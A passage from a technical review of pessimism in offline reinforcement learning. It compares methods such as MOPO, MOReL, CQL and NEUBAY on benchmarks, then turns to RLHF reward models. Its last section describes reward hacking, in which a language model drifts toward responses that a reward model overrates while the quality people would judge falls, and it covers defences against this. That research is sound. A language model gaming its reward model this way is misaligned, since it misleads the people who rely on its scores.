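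In MOPO, the agent simulates short runs from recorded states, subtracts the penalty from the simulated rewards, and trains its policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. Without the penalty, this is the existing algorithm MBPO. On the twelve D4RL walking datasets, MOPO scored higher than MBPO on eleven and averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO. The exception was Hopper with medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 24 and MBPO scored 56. Behavior cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, scored 112 on the same data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

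MOPO did better when the task differed from the one in the data. Yu and colleagues took records of a HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the agent also had to jump. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 1,070 for the best method without a model. MBPO, which uses a model but no penalty, scored 2,971, so the model accounted for much of MOPO's advantage. On a second task, in which a four-legged agent had to run at an angle, MBPO scored 14 and MOPO 2,531.

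### MOReL: stopping where the models disagree

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) train four networks to predict the next state and measure their disagreement as the largest distance between any two predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a low reward at every step.

Their theory assumes a detector that labels a state-action pair as known only if the model's error there is certain to be small. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss is then at most

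(2R/(1 − γ)) × E[γ^T],

where R is the largest reward in absolute terms and T is the time at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown action. At R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 73 if that happens at step 100 and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. Late gaps in the data matter little because of discounting.

The practical detector does not guarantee this, because four networks can agree on a wrong prediction. In the experiments, however, the policy's value in the pessimistic model stayed close to its value in the real simulator and never greatly exceeded it. Kidambi and colleagues also tried planning in the learned model without HALT. The results at first matched those of earlier offline methods, but on three of the four bodies performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates, as the policy began to exploit the model's errors.

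HALT ends a simulated run at the first unknown action, whereas MOPO's agent can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts these methods in one framework and treats the two penalties as parts that designers can combine. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends simulated runs in unreliable regions, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state whose reward is zero.

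### CQL and RAMBO: lower values and hostile models

CQL (conservative Q-learning) needs no world model. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a term to the usual training loss that pushes action values down in general and back up for recorded actions. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes the loss as

usual loss + α × (average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over recorded actions),

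where μ can be any distribution over actions, such as a uniform one.

The effect is easy to calculate for a table of values. Let the usual loss be half the average squared gap between Q and its target, and let π_b(a | s) be the share of the records in state s that contain action a. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × ( μ(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1 ).

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 90 percent of such patients and drug B to 10 percent, and μ is uniform. CQL lowers the value of B by 4α and raises the value of A by 0.44α, so the value of a common action can end up above its target. CQL is designed to give a lower bound on the value of the learned policy, averaged over its actions. For a policy that gives each drug half the time, that average falls by about 1.8α.

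At a fixed α, these shifts depend only on the proportions of the two drugs, so they are the same for ten patients as for ten million. A lower confidence bound would instead move toward the average as records accumulate. So CQL's penalty measures how unusual an action is in the data, which is only a rough guide to how uncertain the action's value is.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) instead trains the world model against the policy. The policy learns to increase its reward in the model, while the model learns to reduce that reward and still predict the recorded transitions well. Where there are many records, the model can change little. Elsewhere it can predict bad outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid those regions. This is a practical method related to Uehara and Sun's worst case over likely models, but gradient training need not find the true worst case.

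### The early scores and what overtook them

Kidambi and colleagues compared methods available in 2020 on the twelve D4RL walking datasets. The methods included SAC, an ordinary online algorithm run on fixed data, and BEAR, which keeps the policy's actions within the range of the recorded ones.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOReL | 64.4 |
| CQL | 54.9 |
| BEAR | 39.8 |
| MOPO | 36.6 |
| SAC, no pessimism | 4.1 |

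The gap between SAC and the rest is too large to be due to chance. The order among the pessimistic methods is less certain, because Kidambi and colleagues copied the other scores from earlier papers, which averaged over different numbers of runs. MOReL's lead also came entirely from Hopper and Walker2d. CQL scored higher than MOReL on all four HalfCheetah datasets.

RAMBO had the best reported results on standard benchmarks in 2022, but newer methods have since overtaken these early methods. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address CQL's tendency to underestimate values. They compute targets from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one, which brings the estimates closer to the value of the behavior policy. Their method consistently beats single-step methods on D4RL, and they prove that it does at least as well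 as the behavior policy.

Other recent methods take a lower confidence bound on the action values. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network with several output heads and use the lowest of their estimates. They report state-of-the-art D4RL results with about as much computation as a single network. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract β times half the gap between two value estimates from their mean. They set β = 1 in all their tests, so the result is the lower of the two estimates. They use this bound to choose safer actions during training and report that doing so improves two existing offline methods on D4RL.

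### Smaller datasets from cautious operators

D4RL's large, varied datasets are easier to learn from than the records of a factory or hospital, where operators rarely experiment. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) therefore built a benchmark from more cautious policies. They trained an agent in each simulator and saved versions that earned about 25, 50 and 75 percent of the expert return. They used these versions to record datasets of 99, 999 and 9,999 runs. The tasks include the three walking bodies, an industrial control problem, stock trading and energy storage in buildings, for a total of 51 combinations.

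They found that the policy that generated the dataset is often too weak a baseline. In most tasks, the recorded actions include random noise, which makes the data more varied but lowers the return. On Hopper with high-quality data, the noisy policy gets a return of 1,551, while the same policy without noise gets 2,294. A company would already be running the noise-free policy, so an offline learner could beat its dataset and still perform worse than the policy it replaces. Behavior cloning usually recovered the performance of the noise-free policy.

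| Method | Share of the 51 tasks where it beat behavior cloning |
|---|---|
| CQL | 84% |
| Learned model, with a penalty for leaving the behavior policy | 57% |
| Learned model, no safeguard | 29% |
| MOPO | 25% |

Only CQL beat behavior cloning by a statistically significant margin, and MOPO was significantly worse. MOPO's results varied greatly. With 999 runs of medium-quality HalfCheetah data, it scored 7,958, the highest of any method, compared with 6,077 for behavior cloning. With high-quality data it scored 2,857, compared with 9,136 for behavior cloning. On Hopper with medium-quality data it scored 20, compared with 1,528. Qin and colleagues suggest that better policies produce less varied data, which makes it harder to learn an accurate model. They also note that MOPO is sensitive to λ and to the length of the simulated runs.

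A successor benchmark, NeoRL2, adds delays and outside disturbances in tasks modeled on industry, nuclear fusion and healthcare. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) introduces a method that had the best result on four of NeoRL2's seven datasets and the highest total. The strongest of the older methods, which included CQL and RAMBO, was TD3+BC, an ordinary algorithm with an added term that rewards copying the data. On such data, staying close to the recorded actions can work better than a more elaborate estimate of uncertainty.

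### When a naive learner does as well

Benchmark entries differ in many ways besides their pessimism. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) isolated the effect of pessimism by comparing four simple learners. One imitates the data. The naive learner plans as if its estimates were exact. The uncertainty-aware learner subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. The proximal learner subtracts a penalty for departing from the recorded policy, and this penalty does not shrink with more data.

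The first experiments used a grid of 64 squares, where the agent moves in four directions and one move in five goes in a random direction. In one experiment, every dataset had 2,000 steps, but the policy that collected them ranged from random to optimal. Imitation improved as the data came closer to optimal behavior. The naive learner did well with random data, which covered most squares, and poorly with data from an almost deterministic policy, which left many squares unvisited. The uncertainty-aware learner did well with both.

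In another experiment, half of the recorded actions were random and the dataset grew from 1 to 200,000 steps. The naive and uncertainty-aware learners both approached the optimal policy, so pessimism made little difference once there was enough varied data. The proximal learner did better than imitation but never became optimal, because its penalty didn't shrink.

Buckman and colleagues then used four small Atari-like games from the MinAtar collection, with 500,000 recorded steps per dataset. They left out the uncertainty-aware learner because they knew of no sound way to compute its penalty for a neural network. The naive learner again did well with exploratory data and poorly with near-optimal data. The proximal learner matched the performance recorded in good data and improved on it somewhat when the data was more random. The exception was Freeway, where the naive learner was almost optimal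 with partly random data and the proximal learner barely improved on imitation. The proximal penalty evidently kept the agent too close to a mediocre policy when the data contained enough information to do better.

The games have only three trials per setting, so small differences between learners mean little. The overall pattern agrees with the theory, in which naive learning needs data on every policy and pessimistic learning needs data on only one good policy.

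### Whether the penalty measures ignorance

Buckman and colleagues classify MOPO and MOReL as uncertainty-aware methods but doubt that an ensemble of networks measures uncertainty properly. The networks learn from the same data and differ mainly in their random starting weights. Their disagreement is a sign of missing data, but no theorem guarantees that it is large wherever the error is large.

In many ensemble methods based on action values, every network trains toward the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that shared targets can produce estimates that are in effect optimistic. They gave each network its own target and applied the lower confidence bound only when choosing the policy. On D4RL's difficult maze tasks, this beat well-tuned earlier methods by a wide margin. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less computation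 but did not perform as well.

Nguyen and colleagues' later design goes against both findings, since its heads share weights and train toward a target from the lowest head. It scores well on D4RL, but those scores don't establish that its bound is accurate. Only the number of heads controls how pessimistic it is. If the heads' errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest of two would be 0.56 standard deviations below the mean on average, the lowest of ten 1.54, and the lowest of fifty 2.25. Adding heads provides much less protection when they make the same mistake.

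In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several formulas for a world model's uncertainty with the model's actual errors. They also ran an automatic search over the formula, λ, the number of networks and the length of simulated runs. The best settings were very different from those that earlier researchers had chosen by hand, and they scored much higher. A published score for MOPO therefore depends partly on how well someone tuned it.

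Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question whether model error is the main problem. They replaced the learned model with the true, error-free simulator, and the methods failed completely without the penalty. If the penalty worked by guarding against model error, the methods should have done at least as well without it.

The short simulated runs explain this. Suppose each run starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps, and the agent can reach state X only on the fifth step. The update for that step uses the estimated value of X. But no run continues from X, so no update corrects that estimate. If it is too high, the error spreads to earlier states and draws the policy toward X. Sims and colleagues call X an edge-of-reach state.

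A penalty on model uncertainty helps with this problem by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where the penalty is large, so the policy avoids them. With a perfect model, the uncertainty is zero and the protection disappears. Sims and colleagues fixed the failure by applying pessimism to the value estimates instead, using an ensemble of value networks. Their experiment still supports pessimism, but about the values rather than the model. The failure should be less of a problem for MOReL, which is designed to avoid very short runs, and for Ni and colleagues' NEUBAY, which uses long simulated runs without an explicit penalty.

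### Choosing the strength of the penalty without trials

Every method here has a setting that controls its caution: λ in MOPO, the disagreement threshold in MOReL, α in CQL. Theory gives little help in choosing it. For an uncertainty-aware learner with pessimism α between 0 and 1, Buckman and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

min over π of { shortfall of π + (1 + α)μ(π) } + (1 − α) × the largest μ of any policy,

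where μ(π) is the uncertainty about the value of π. If a near-optimal policy has an uncertainty of 1 and the least certain policy has 20, the bound is about 21 at α = 0 and 2 at α = 1. However, no μ(π) exceeds the largest one, so this bound is always lowest at α = 1. It therefore can't identify the cases where less pessimism would work better, although Buckman and colleagues expect the best value to lie between the extremes.

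Researchers usually try several penalty strengths in the simulator and keep the best. Buckman and colleagues object that this violates the offline setting, because running a policy in the environment provides information that an offline learner is supposed to lack. The NeoRL scores above come from this kind of selection, with 1,000 test runs per policy. A hospital that tested ten penalty strengths this way would need 10,000 patients, and most of them would be treated by a policy that the hospital later rejected.

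The D4RL paper proposed tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others as a compromise. This works only if the best settings carry over between tasks. The computing time needed for tuning also affects which methods researchers compare. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) left RAMBO out of its NeoRL comparison partly because finding suitable settings would have required too much computation.

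The fully offline alternative is to estimate each candidate policy's value from the records. Qin and colleagues tried this on the nine Walker2d datasets with fitted Q evaluation, which learns the action values of a fixed policy from the data. They rescaled the true returns so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best scored 1. A random choice would have scored 0.43 on average, while the policy with the highest estimate scored 0.09. Choosing the highest estimate did worse than choosing at random on all nine datasets, and the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was about zero.

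The optimizer's curse is a likely reason, since each dataset had hundreds of candidate policies. Even if a pessimistic learner avoids overrated actions during training, its user can still pick an overrated policy afterward.

*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to tune CQL for robots without live trials. The user tracks quantities such as the average action value during training to diagnose overfitting or underfitting, much as in supervised learning, and then adjusts the network or stops training earlier.

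### Evidence from outside simulators

Kumar, Singh and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence from real robots. Their procedure produced effective policies without online tuning for three manipulation tasks on two robots that learned from camera images. This shows that a conservative method can work outside simulation, but three tasks are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

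Fu and colleagues cite earlier successes of offline reinforcement learning in robotics, recommendation and dialogue, but most of that work did not test pessimism itself. One exception is a dialogue system by Jaques and colleagues (2019). Buckman and colleagues classify its algorithm as a form of proximal pessimism.

Clinical evidence is weaker because researchers can't run the learned policy on the patients in the records. Kondrup and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained CQL on intensive care records to choose ventilator settings, but did not treat any patients with the policy. Its recommendations stayed within ranges that clinical trials had found safe, and its estimated value was higher than the physicians'. Only the safe ranges give much reason for confidence, because the value estimate came from fitted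 Q evaluation, which did worse than chance at choosing policies on Walker2d.

Nearly all the evidence that pessimism helps comes from games and simulated bodies. The field evidence consists of a few robot and dialogue experiments and some retrospective studies of medical records. None of this work measures how often a pessimistic policy prevents serious harm in regular use, although preventing such harm is the main reason to want one in a hospital or factory.

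## Experiments that remove or relax the penalty

A pessimistic policy keeps avoiding poorly known actions throughout deployment, even though every step brings new evidence about the world. Some researchers train agents to use that evidence. These agents maximize average value over the plausible worlds, with a weaker penalty or none, and limit losses by detecting mistakes and changing course.

### Policies with memory

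Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, treat the true world as a draw from the posterior P(M | D) over MDPs, given the dataset D. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest

E[ value of π in M ], where M is drawn from P(M | D).

This is the same as finding the best policy for a game in which each episode takes place in a randomly drawn world and the agent isn't told which one. A decision problem with hidden elements is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an epistemic POMDP, because the real world is fully observable and the agent only lacks data about it.

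If an agent knows its MDP, it needs only the current state to act optimally. In an epistemic POMDP, earlier steps also matter, because they help reveal which MDP the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the current state and the updated posterior weights together are enough to act optimally.

One of their examples is a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. An image indicates the right door, but the agent has learned from few images and sometimes misreads them. Suppose it gives one door a 70 percent chance and each of the others 10 percent. A policy without memory that picks the most likely door gets out 70 percent of the time and otherwise pushes against the same locked door for the rest of the episode. Choosing doors at random eventually gets the agent out, but takes 3.2 attempts on average even with the best possible probabilities. A policy with memory needs 1.6 attempts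 on average and never more than four. A penalty on uncertain doors would not help, since a pessimistic policy without memory also repeats its first choice.

### What an untried action is worth

Memory can make it worthwhile to take an action just to see what happens. Suppose arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull, while arm 2 gives either 0.9 on every pull or nothing on every pull, with equal odds. For a single decision, arm 1 is better because arm 2's expected reward is only 0.45. Over 100 decisions, an agent with memory can pull arm 2 once and then stay with the better arm. Its expected total is 0.45 + 99 × 0.7 = 69.75, compared with 50 for always pulling arm 1. Trying arm 2 once would raise the expected total even if arm 2 had only a 2 percent chance of being the better arm.

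Memory alone doesn't produce this behavior. An agent that remembers everything but plans for the worse of the two worlds assumes that arm 2 gives no reward. It never pulls arm 2, because under that assumption a trial would reduce its total reward by 0.5 and gain nothing. Uehara and Sun's posterior sampling averages over worlds, but it considers only policies without memory, so it can't plan to learn from a trial.

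### First tests of adaptation

A full posterior over worlds is too complex to compute in most applications, so Ghosh and colleagues' method, APE-V, uses an ensemble of value networks instead. After each step, APE-V lowers the weight of networks whose value predictions fit the observed result poorly. The policy takes the current weights as input and is optimized for the highest weighted average value.

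After training on data from 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31 percent of new mazes, compared with 23 percent for a version that used a lower confidence bound. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79 and 75 percent, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The APE-V paper describes the improvement on D4RL as relatively minor and suggests that the D4RL datasets seldom leave the agent with several distinct hypotheses to choose between.

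APE-V still trains its value networks with a pessimistic algorithm, so these D4RL results don't show what happens without a penalty. Ni and colleagues removed the penalty altogether.

### A bandit with one arm missing

The first experiment uses a bandit whose first arm pays 1 half of the time and otherwise 0. The dataset contains 1,000 draws of this arm and none of the second. An ensemble of networks trained on these data makes similar predictions for the first arm, but its predictions for the second range from well below 0.5 to well above it. The estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large for the second arm.

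At test time each agent has 100 pulls, and the second arm's true mean ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent always pulls the first arm and earns about 0.5 per pull. The Bayesian agent, which has memory and no penalty, briefly tries the second arm and then settles on one of the two. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the second arm's mean is below 0.5, and clearly better when that mean is above 0.5.

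Trying the second arm risks a much smaller loss than never trying it. If its mean is 0.01, ten trial pulls reduce the agent's expected reward by 4.9 units, from 50. If its mean is 0.99, an agent that never tries it loses 49 units. The case for trying the arm would be weaker with fewer total pulls, or if a single trial could do lasting damage.

### Robust and Bayesian coverage

Ni and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on how well the data cover a policy. For a policy π and a model m, let f(m) be the model's mean squared error along π's path, and g(m) its mean squared error on the data. Uehara and Sun's coefficient, here the robust-coverage ratio, is the largest f(m)/g(m) over the uncertainty set. The Bayesian-coverage ratio is

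E[f(m)] / E[g(m)],

where both averages run over the posterior. It is never larger than the robust ratio over the same models, and it can be finite when the robust ratio is infinite. Suppose one model has 90 percent of the posterior weight and a squared error of 0.0001 everywhere. A second model has 10 percent, matches the truth on the data, and has a squared error of 0.25 along π's path. The second model makes the robust ratio infinite, while the Bayesian ratio is about 279.

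For γ above 1/2, their theorem states that there is a dataset, an uncertainty set and a posterior for which, with some positive probability δ₀, the Bayes-optimal policy beats the robust one in the true world by more than

(8R/(1 − γ)²) √(log(|M|/δ₀)/n) × (√C_robust − √C_Bayes).

R is the largest reward, |M| is the number of models in the uncertainty set, and n is the number of records. C_robust is the robust ratio of the robust policy. C_Bayes is the larger of two Bayesian ratios, one for the truly optimal policy and one for the Bayes-optimal policy. An advantage is more likely when the dataset is small or covers the wrong actions.

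The theorem only proves that such a case exists, and the case in the proof is weaker than the formula suggests. The proof uses a bandit with two candidate models that differ only in the mean of one rarely drawn arm. The robust policy never pulls that arm, so both models predict the policy's rewards equally well, and its robust ratio is 0 by the definition above. The last factor therefore can't be positive, so the formula doesn't guarantee any advantage.

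A finite Bayesian ratio also doesn't guarantee that the bound on the Bayesian agent's loss will shrink with more data. In the two-model example, ten times as much data might shrink the first model's squared error to 0.00001, but it would leave the second model's error unchanged, because more draws of a familiar arm give no information about an untried one. The ratio would rise to about 2,800, and the bound, which depends on C_Bayes/n, would hardly change. The bandit experiment is therefore better evidence for the Bayesian approach than the theorem is.

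### Long imagined runs instead of a penalty

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", applies the approach to larger problems.

1. Train 128 networks to predict the next state and reward, and keep the 100 that do best on held-out data. They stand in for the posterior.
2. Pick a recorded history and one network at random. Starting where the history ends, let the policy act in the world that this network predicts.
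3. End the run at the first step where the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, or when the episode is over.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps, with no penalty on the reward. The policy is a recurrent network, which can remember the whole history.

Each run keeps the same network throughout, so the policy can learn to infer which world it is in.

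Without a penalty, some other mechanism has to control overestimation. NEUBAY relies mainly on the length of the runs. After H imagined steps, the target for the starting action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × (estimated value of what follows).

The target adds imagined rewards from the world model to a last term from the value network. The world model can be fairly accurate, but the value network tends to overrate unfamiliar actions. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in the last term adds 95 to the target after five steps, 53 after 64 steps and less than 1 after 512. Longer runs therefore address the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found with short runs.

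Errors accumulate over long runs because each prediction starts from the previous one. NEUBAY limits how far the predicted state can move in one step by using layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals. Without layer normalization, the worst runs' errors exploded in 16 of 18 combinations of training and test data. The stopping rule also cuts off runs before they reach the regions with the largest errors.

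NEUBAY ends a model rollout when uncertainty is too high, but does not lower the reward for uncertain actions. It estimates the rest of the return with its own value function, so an unfamiliar action can still receive a high value. In MOReL, the HALT state gives such actions a low value.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on simulated walking, a robot hand and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The other methods in the table all learn a world model and use some form of pessimism.

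| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of those 7. On Walker2d with medium data, for instance, it scored 106.4, compared with a previous best of 95.5.

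The method's performance depended on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On Hopper with medium data, it scored 54, while the best method scored 111. In the two largest mazes, it almost never reached the goal, while the best competing method reached it about 60 percent of the time. This pattern broadly agrees with the theory, in which pessimism does best when the data closely follow a good policy.

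The imagined runs were far longer than the few steps common in earlier work. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues set a stricter limit on disagreement, which kept most runs to about ten steps or fewer, the average D4RL walking score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The estimated values rose far above what the policies earned, as expected from the analysis of short runs.

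They also added an uncertainty penalty back into NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The table shows the average score at each penalty strength λ, excluding the robot-hand and maze datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
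| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, the penalty was unnecessary at best, but some datasets did need it. On Hopper with medium data, a penalty of 0.2 nearly doubled the score, from 54 to 106. The comparison also somewhat favors NEUBAY, because Ni and colleagues tuned its other settings without a penalty. Like most of their rivals, they chose those settings by testing policies in the true simulator.

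The missing penalty does not fully explain the weak results on narrow data. Adding a penalty made the maze results worse, and two of the weaker results on the walking tasks stayed below those of the best competing methods at every penalty strength tested. Ni and colleagues suspect that the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly when the data are narrow.

Another experiment removed the policy's memory. The average score rose slightly on the NeoRL walking tasks, from 64.7 to 66.8, and fell on D4RL walking from 80.1 to 75.8, mostly because of one Hopper dataset. In the four mazes it fell from 43.2 to 1.3. NEUBAY's scores on most walking tasks therefore do not depend on learning after deployment. They show that long runs can protect against overestimation in place of a penalty, which is a different benefit from the one in the bandit. Memory matters in the mazes, where NEUBAY still scores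 far below the best pessimistic method.

### From pessimistic training to online learning

NEUBAY adapts through memory alone, without changing its networks after deployment. In offline-to-online learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset and then continues training on its own experience.

Pessimism during offline training can hinder later learning. If the trained policy takes some action only once in a million decisions, the agent will probably never take it during 100,000 steps of further training, and so can't learn that the action was better than estimated. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that will keep learning should leave offline training with a reasonable chance of trying such actions. They add that further training often narrows the range of actions even more, so the problem may not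 correct itself.

Earlier work also had to protect the policy during the switch from offline to online training. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a second value function for the online phase, so that the agent doesn't have to rely only on the one it learned offline. The new function's estimates start out random, which could ruin a good policy, so the method trains it on the offline data and some new experience from the existing policy before it begins updating the policy.

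In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that choices about how to move from offline to online training can succeed in one setting and fail completely in another. They propose that online training should preserve the pretrained policy or the dataset, whichever is stronger, while still allowing the agent to learn. Their results strongly agreed with this rule's predictions in 45 of 63 cases and contradicted them in 3.

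The right amount of pessimism also depends on whether the task changes after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same data but with different balances between high predicted reward and low uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the one in the data, while the most optimistic did best when the task had changed.

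The paper's method, HiP3, therefore postpones the choice. During offline training, it builds a pool of policies with different balances. It then tries them on the online task and keeps a shortlist. At each step, a bandit algorithm picks a policy from the shortlist based on the current state, adding a bonus for policies it has little experience with in similar states. Only the chosen policy is trained further.

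In the main tests, HiP3 trained online for 100,000 steps on each of the twelve D4RL walking datasets. The changed tasks had different gravity, friction, noise and rewards. AWAC, PEX and Cal-QL are earlier methods that also train offline first, whereas MBPO started from scratch online.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, no offline data | 71.9 | 59.4 |
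| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |
| PEX | 54.4 | 40.3 |

On average, the three earlier methods did worse than MBPO, which had never seen the data. This is consistent with the idea that a cautious start can hinder later learning, but MBPO's advantage could also come from its learned world model, which lets it get more out of each online step. The ranking reverses for the same task with medium-expert data, where AWAC averaged 107, Cal-QL 105 and HiP3 93. There is little to gain from exploring when the data already contain excellent behavior and nothing has changed.

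The pool of policies accounts for part of HiP3's advantage. A version with a single policy had a lower average score on all twelve changed tasks. Trying out the policies beforehand requires extra runs on the real task, but on four changed tasks, replacing those runs with fitted Q evaluation lowered the average score only from 82.1 to 78.4. The same kind of estimate did worse than chance in NeoRL's Walker2d tests, but it was used there to pick the single best policy rather than to draw up a shortlist, as it is here.

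As with earlier methods, HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online training. In a simulator, this only delays reaching the final score, but in a hospital the first patients would receive worse treatment.

### The cost of exploring after deployment

All these agents depend on being able to recover from a bad trial. Suppose arm 2 in the earlier example has probability q of being a trap, where one pull ends all future reward, and otherwise gives a reward of 0.9 on every pull. Over 100 pulls, the expected total reward is then 90(1 − q) for arm 2 and 50 for arm 1. An agent that maximizes expected reward would choose arm 2 whenever q is below 44 percent. Memory can't help after the agent falls into the trap, because no action can restore the reward. A pessimistic agent that considers the trap plausible would stay with arm 1.

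A large enough loss would also make the averaging agent refuse, but only if its posterior assigns the trap enough probability. Nothing in particular would lead an ensemble of networks to predict a trap if its training data contained none.

The benchmarks here contain no irreversible harm. A simulated walker that falls begins its next episode undamaged, and a bandit arm that gives no reward wastes one turn. The results therefore support removing the penalty where mistakes have minor consequences and the agent has time to benefit from what it learns, but they provide no evidence about settings where a single mistake can cause permanent harm. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

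Benchmarks rarely measure how well an agent improves after deployment, and Ni, Jain and colleagues propose judging agents by their total return over several consecutive episodes. This measure would favor fast learning and include any return lost to early exploration. But if every episode starts afresh, even a disaster in the first would count only as one low score.

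## Experiments with pessimistic reward models in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on human preferences face much the same problem as in offline reinforcement learning. People compare a limited number of responses, but the developers need scores for many responses that nobody has compared.

### A fixed set of preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two stages. In the first, people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns from their choices to give a score r to any response. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model,

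P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

under which a response that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of comparisons. In the second stage, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model to write responses with high scores. The language model is the policy, a prompt is a state and a whole response is an action, so this is a contextual bandit.

In PPO, the policy keeps generating new responses, as in online learning, but the reward model scores them, and all the information about human preferences comes from the fixed dataset. As training continues, the responses become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's errors matter more. The policy moves toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. The score keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it rises at first and then often falls. Researchers call this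 overoptimization or reward hacking.

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled the comparisons, a smaller reward model learned from the labels, and the gold model then scored the policy. Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimization but did not remove it.

The standard protection is a KL penalty, which changes the reward to

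r(x, a) − β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ),

where x is the prompt and π_ref is the language model before this stage. This is a form of proximal pessimism, so at a fixed β the penalty doesn't shrink as people make more comparisons.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several reward models R₁, …, R_k on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They test two pessimistic scores:

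worst case: minᵢ Rᵢ(x, a)

uncertainty-weighted: mean of the Rᵢ(x, a) − λ × variance of the Rᵢ(x, a).

Suppose five reward models score one response 0.8, 1, 1, 1.2 and 6, and all score another response 1.5. The first response has the higher average (2 versus 1.5), but the second has the higher minimum (1.5 versus 0.8) and the higher uncertainty-weighted score at λ = 0.5 (1.5 versus about 0).

Taking the minimum of several models' scores works only if the scores have a common zero point. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt leaves its Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, but its score would then almost never be the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

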